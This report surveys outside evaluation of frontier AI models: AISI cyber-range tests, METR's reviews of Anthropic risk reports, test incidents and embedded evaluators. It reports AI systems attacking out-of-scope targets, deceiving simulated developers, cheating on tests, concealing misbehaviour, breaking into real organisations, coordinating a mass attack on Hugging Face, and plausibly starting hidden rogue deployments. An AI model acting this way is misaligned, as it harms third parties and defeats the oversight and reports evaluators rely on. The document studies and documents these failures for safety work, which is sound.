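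AISI now has far more money than CAISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has £360 million in government backing, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million for the year. AISI was also the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

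AISI tests models' hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without touching real systems. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

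AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance may explain some of the difference between three successes and six. But AISI found the later version stronger overall, and warns that a model can improve notably without a new release. A developer that relies on an outside test of an early version may therefore underestimate the model it releases, a problem OpenAI had already acknowledged with GPT-4.

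The results showed Anthropic that Mythos Preview could attack at least a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access. How it would do against a well-defended network remained unknown, because the range had no defenders or defensive software and did not penalise a model for actions that would normally set off alarms. The scores were also a lower bound, since AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

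Meanwhile, AISI's shorter exercises were becoming too easy. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and uses these exercises to estimate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months; by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI allowed it only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI could still tell from the exercises that the model was very capable, but could not use them to find the upper limit of its abilities.

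AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and up-to-date protections. AISI did not plant a route through it. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research network.

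AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

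Zero Energy was a much better test of attacks on protected systems than The Last Ones, but AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The results are better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. The range had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack, and no cloud services or real users. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

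Some of these conditions made the task easier than a real attack. However, AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's security, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

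OpenAI had already concluded from its own investigation that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, so the classification did not depend on this result. Zero Energy gives the decision some outside support, since the models received only a goal and had to devise their own techniques. But the Critical threshold probably requires a well-defended target, and it is debatable whether a network without a security team counts as one.

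*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial security company Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, a set of tasks in which a model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. These tasks avoid some of the artificiality of a simulated network. The paper reports a sharp increase in ability for Astra. Success on such a task is direct evidence about a product that people use, though defeating one product is not the same as defeating a defended organisation.

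### A test of unrequested attacks

The cyber ranges measure what a model can do when told to attack. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra tends to attempt attacks that fall outside its instructions. Before the model's public release, AISI gave it a simulated security exercise and recorded whether it also attempted a supply-chain attack, which means inserting harmful code into software that other people rely on.

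GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also used fake identities to deceive simulated developers.

The testers wanted to see behaviour that might appear only late in a long task, without running the whole task each time. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so software that runs AI agents periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that the testers used such summaries to place the model partway through a task and control what it knew. They also ran some versions without summaries. They could read Astra's full chain of thought, and they had switched off the cyber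 safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

The rate may depend partly on how the testers worded the exercise. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which could be read as an invitation. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. But unclear instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

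OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. One piece of evidence was a simulation of internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks for Astra, against 73 for Sol. Astra was therefore flagged about once in every 1,600 tasks. Astra's flagged cases included bypassing a safeguard on a live system and using a credential it had found to read private messages.

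Both results can be correct. OpenAI's simulation covered tens of thousands of coding tasks, most of which probably gave the model little reason to attack anyone. AISI concentrated on one kind of assignment that had already gone wrong with another model. A model can behave better on average but worse in a particular situation, which an average over ordinary work can easily hide.

AISI's test revealed a specific failure that needed correcting and gave OpenAI a reason not to rely on the model's judgement about scope, neither of which OpenAI's average could show. AISI suggested that OpenAI might need to supplement its standard safeguards with monitoring and sandboxes (sealed environments for running software). The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, where the safeguards would be on. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently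 if it recognised the simulation. Because the testers worked from an earlier incident, they could also have missed a kind of failure that nobody had yet seen.

### METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's autonomy by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. As in AISI's cyber exercises, length means how long the task would take skilled people. A longer time horizon suggests that a model could do more of a researcher's or engineer's work alone, which is relevant to the thresholds for automated research. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

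In June 2026, METR tried the same kind of measurement on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire about its main safety claims. But the model had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses forbidden methods instead of doing the task as intended. On one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

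METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, depending on what it did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

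None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that copies the answer has not shown that it could do the work, so counting the attempt as a success probably overstates its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have succeeded without copying. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a highly capable model. As a result, the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

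METR considered none of the three values robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI therefore received an outside opinion that the model was below the threshold, but not an independent measurement to support it. If OpenAI's scores were misleading, METR's conclusion could also be wrong.

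The cheating was useful evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, some of which involved the model concealing misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But METR would not necessarily be reassured if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, because that model might be better aligned or might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that testing a model before release cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

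Other testers have also found models cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also examines how the model obtained it.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Testers often switch off the filters that would stop a model from hacking so that they can find out what it can do. In the summer of 2026, several such tests affected people and organisations that were not involved in them. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two cases involving outside testers. Both were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, which came from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

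The first incident took place at Irregular. The company meant to isolate the exercise and had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the test to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and then found and used credentials for it. OpenAI emphasised that the model had not needed a sophisticated escape. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

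Anthropic had disclosed a similar failure in late July. Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations, Help Net Security reports. Here too, a misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the internet. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in its environment, but OpenAI does not name those developers in its account.

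In the second case OpenAI disclosed, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Of the 19 actions it recorded, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

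Developers and testers shared responsibility in these cases. The developers supplied capable models with safeguards removed, and the testers controlled the environments. Telling a model that it had no internet access offered no protection when it did have access, and a model acting on the assumption that it was in an exercise had less reason for restraint.

Irregular paused the affected evaluations, notified the third parties and added safeguards to its testing environment. It also began writing a paper on how to contain such tests. OpenAI promised to review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope and handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, monitoring, credential handling, conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting. These were plans as of August, and OpenAI did not say which would become requirements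 for its testers.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test. Restricting internet access may make a model seem less capable than it is, because a real attacker would have the internet.

AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. A misconfigured router in that test gave the models an unintended advantage, but no way to reach anyone outside.

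## Outside review of risk reports and incidents

Outside reviewers can examine a developer's reasoning as well as its models. They read the developer's argument that its models pose little risk, ask for the evidence behind it, and judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose a company claims that its coding agents could not do serious damage unnoticed. Testing the model shows how well it can hide an attack, but a reviewer also needs to know how much of the agents' work the company monitors, how often the monitors miss something, and whether anyone reads the alerts. An incident investigation uses similar records but starts from something that has already gone wrong.

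### The functions of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, divides third-party assessment into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own work. The outsider might rerun a test, which is most useful when a model has scored just below a threshold, or examine the method, as METR did for OpenAI's worst-case experiments on gpt-oss, according to its *Updates*. The Forum also describes a "holistic review", which follows the developer's reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are of this kind. Such a review can catch typical faults, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

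In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods to test whether the developer's conclusion holds. AISI does this with simulated company networks, and other outside experts do it by trying to jailbreak a model. Two independent methods that reach the same conclusion provide stronger evidence than one method applied twice.

Supplementation gives the developer expertise it lacks. Anthropic, for example, uses a virology test that SecureBio designed. The specialist helps build the assessment but does not judge the result, so a company can consult many specialists without anyone outside checking its conclusions.

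The Forum acknowledges two weaknesses in holistic review. Documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice. A review also covers a system at only one point in time, while the system keeps changing.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They wrote it as practice for duties that the Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. They considered nine routes to such a catastrophe, including a model poisoning its successor's training data, planting hidden weaknesses in code, and copying itself out of the company. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

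METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the material Anthropic gave its outside reviewers. From 20 August 2025, a small METR team had the unredacted draft and a version showing what Anthropic planned to remove. Anthropic also provided a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below its ASL-4 threshold for autonomy.

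METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and that it had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. Anthropic completed the list, but METR could not publish the answers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview is a weak check, because one employee is unlikely to know about every part of a model's training.

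METR also asked for more detail on five matters:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors;
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model;
- how much the effective computation behind the models had grown from one to the next;
- how far training had put pressure on the chain of thought;
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

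Anthropic responded on all five. It had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its policy. METR could not directly verify the computation figures.

The question about the chain of thought led to the most important correction. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to leave the intention out of its written reasoning and still act on it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model to do this had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that this might not have been true, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only tested the model would probably not have discovered the mistake.

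Anthropic's argument rested on three general claims about Opus 4, and METR accepted each of them at least for the most part:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | An objection from METR |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of work alone | Agree | With very expensive supporting software, it might reliably complete some hour-long tasks |
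| On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Mostly agree | The claim may not hold for simple reasoning, such as recognising a test |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions | Mostly agree | Evaluation awareness may have distorted the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed |

METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning by something like instinct, without writing it down, and that Anthropic's evaluations might not have revealed this. METR considered such reasoning unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. That agreement depended heavily on those limited abilities. The same gaps in the evidence would matter much more for a model that could carry out a long and complicated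 plan.

The review also changed the published report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had corrected its text. METR judged the redactions reasonable. They concealed training details that could help competitors or people seeking to misuse the models, and Anthropic marked each one. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also described the kind of information it had withheld about the growth in computation, so readers could see that METR had relied on a figure they did not have.

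### The February 2026 risk report

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and based its agreement partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), went further and concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish its claim. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest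 improvements to its supporting software.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But questioning only the people whose answers implied more risk can bias the result towards lower risk. The survey's introduction also told employees that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities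 that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage low estimates. Its own experiments on programmers' productivity also led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

METR also objected that Anthropic had only tried to rule out full automation, when AI could greatly speed up research well before that point. This objection would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could accelerate enough to create the dangers Anthropic described. METR wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator of automation in other sciences, although it thought AI research probably was one.

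METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Public experience is available only for released models, so a reviewer of a model that a company uses only internally would have to rely much more on the company's own evidence.

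METR published two versions of the review because Anthropic intended to correct its report in response to the first. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April 2026, and the update anticipates Anthropic's changes. METR dropped two issues from the update:

- One of the five employees had never directly answered the crucial question after the follow-up, yet Anthropic had counted this person as saying no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.
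- The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software. Anthropic had left this word out of its report, which slightly overstated the result.

METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original rather than the update. The update's list of objections does not mention that Anthropic had misreported its main piece of evidence, although an appendix explains the change. METR's criticism reached the public even though Anthropic had the right to veto it. During the pilot, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants to limit veto rights to redactions in future.

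METR did not examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, a subject in which it lacks expertise. SecureBio reviewed them as a separate pilot. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for some contractors for eleven months. It later corrected its rating of the risk from very low to low. SecureBio could not have discovered the gap by checking the report's argument, because Anthropic itself had missed it when writing the report in February. Finding such a fault requires inspecting the systems in operation.

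### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of this assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR had raised much the same objection to the pilot.

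METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report with very different access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

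Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data with METR for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold should prompt a company to prepare before the danger becomes serious. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

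METR published this review on 5 November. Five days later, Zinner reports, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its automated research threshold. The dates alone do not show that METR's review influenced the company. The review appeared nearly four months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. A review this slow can improve the next report and hold a company to account for the last one, but it comes too late to inform decisions about the models it covers.

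### METR's Frontier Risk Report

When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it responded to an argument the company had written. METR made its own assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined what risk their AI agents, if misaligned, posed inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March.

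A system card covers one model at its release, whereas METR assessed each company over a period, including its use of unreleased models. The danger also depends on which systems the agents can reach and who monitors them, and a company can change both without training a new model. METR therefore designed the assessment to be repeated. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, reports that METR planned another round later in 2026 with any company willing to take part.

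The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR could also read the models' chains of thought. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. The companies had no other editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR placed a staff member inside Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses.

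METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. It did not think they could expand such a deployment or keep it hidden from a serious investigation. Doing so would require a long series of good decisions, and the agents made obvious mistakes. They could complete almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 to 20 hours. They were much worse at work that needed judgement and gave little immediate feedback.

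The word "motive" could overstate the evidence, much of which came from cheating. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task might also take computing power it hasn't been given if it needs more. This is a plausible reason for starting a small rogue deployment, but it does not show that the agent has a lasting aim of its own.

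The main advantage of this design over reviewing a risk report is that METR chose the question. A developer that writes its own report can leave out a danger it has not considered, and the reviewer may not think to ask about it. But METR still depended on the companies for information about how they used their agents, and the results cover only companies that chose to take part.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

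The Forum's functions do not quite cover finding out what a group of agents did in an incident and why. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate. At first they had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

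The investigators published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those had joined the attack. METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation was scored, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

Three people worked on site for six days, which gave them at most 18 working days in total. At one minute each, reading every message and file would have taken about 146 eight-hour days. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said the field lacks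 good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

An inquiry of this length can still establish that the agents coordinated. A person can read a message and confirm that one agent asked another for help with the attack, and a few dozen such messages are enough to prove coordination, even if the AI analysts made mistakes elsewhere. The total number of participants is less certain, because it depends on how consistently a person or program classified hundreds of agents, but an error of a few dozen would not change the main finding.

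The agents' motives are harder to establish because the investigators had to infer them from what the agents wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its behaviour. The many agents involved may also have had different motives. The explanation about the scoring is therefore best read as the most likely account of the records the team examined.

A six-day investigation is least able to show that something did not happen. If AI analysts search a large set of records and report no other serious misconduct, they may have missed it. METR later proposed that outside researchers studying unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. With that access, investigators could recreate the conditions of an incident, change one at a time and see whether the behaviour returned. This would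 test motive much better than reading messages afterwards.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's own inquiry shows how an AI-assisted search can miss an incident. The company had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of what the models did, and this search found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026. But the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

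Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is some evidence that the method works, but four cases are too few to estimate how often it would miss one. An independent check would be especially valuable because Anthropic used its own model to look for misconduct by its own models.

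METR may not yet have published a report on Anthropic's incidents. Its list of updates contained no such report on 23 November 2026, but the list was incomplete. It omitted the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation, both of which METR had published by then.

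## Evaluators working inside the companies

An outside reviewer who tests a model or reads a risk report depends on what the developer hands over. In an embedded evaluation, the reviewer's staff work within the company for weeks or months, usually on its premises and computers. They can look through internal records themselves and ask employees how things work in practice. METR had already tried this on a small scale when one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic for the Frontier Risk Report.

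### The summer pilot and the September pledges

OpenAI ran a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August 2026, separately from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents.

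OpenAI received a 61-page report. On 22 October, the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood had no right to reveal whether it had redacted anything, so readers could not tell whether the summary was complete. The pilot gave OpenAI useful criticism of its own system, but outsiders had little basis for judging the company. METR and Redwood both said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

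On 12 September, a month after the pilot ended, Dario Amodei called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. Anthropic promised these evaluators the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

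Employees differ in what they can see, so the promise of employee-like access is imprecise. But a safety employee can normally ask any colleague a question, read discussions in shared channels, and follow up on something unexpected without negotiating a new agreement. An embedded evaluator with comparable access should be able to do the same.

An evaluator with access may still not be free to publish its findings. Employees who discover something alarming usually have no right to tell the public, so an evaluator with the same access and rights as an employee could be of little use to outsiders. METR addressed this on 14 October, when it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

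Publication was harder to negotiate. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a new training method that makes a model much more capable for the same computing power would interest both rivals and anyone trying to estimate when the company's models will become dangerous. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

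### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

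The exclusion of architecture is the most important of the three for judging risk. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators who did not know this might trust the chain of thought too much. Anthropic is worried about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic decides when to make these exceptions.

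METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. This is a large improvement on METR's earlier terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

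In return, the METR team has signed binding agreements and works in isolation. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The isolation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also keeps the team's six members from easily asking the rest of METR for a second opinion.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience, and six people cannot audit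 a frontier developer. A team with employee-level access also receives as many documents as an employee does, and has to read them while designing its own evaluations.

A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week. If all six evaluators spent 40 hours a week reading these records, at one minute per record, they would read 14,400, or about one in seven. They can sample the records or concentrate on the most suspicious ones. A good sample can reveal a common fault but is much less likely to reveal a rare one.

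#### The three tiers

Anthropic is building a three-tier system for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and the same access as an employee. METR is in the top tier and is the only evaluator with this level of access.

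SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the same chapter in the August report. Anthropic said it would then consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights. For now, the arrangement is uneven because METR lacks expertise in these weapons, while SecureBio, the specialist, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

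Accenture's position is less clear. Its AI business, Faculty, is to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing (attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail) and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Those limits apply to Accenture's evaluators even if they work inside Anthropic. Anthropic also reported early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

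### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a separate task. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI started from a particular question and listed what the assessor would need to answer it, whereas Anthropic had started from what its own risk staff can see and listed exceptions.

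**Apollo Research** is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect it. Apollo has divided this question into four claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers will get relevant code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They can also query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and this could show when a bad tendency first appeared.

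OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

The rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive part of Apollo's terms. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing information it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

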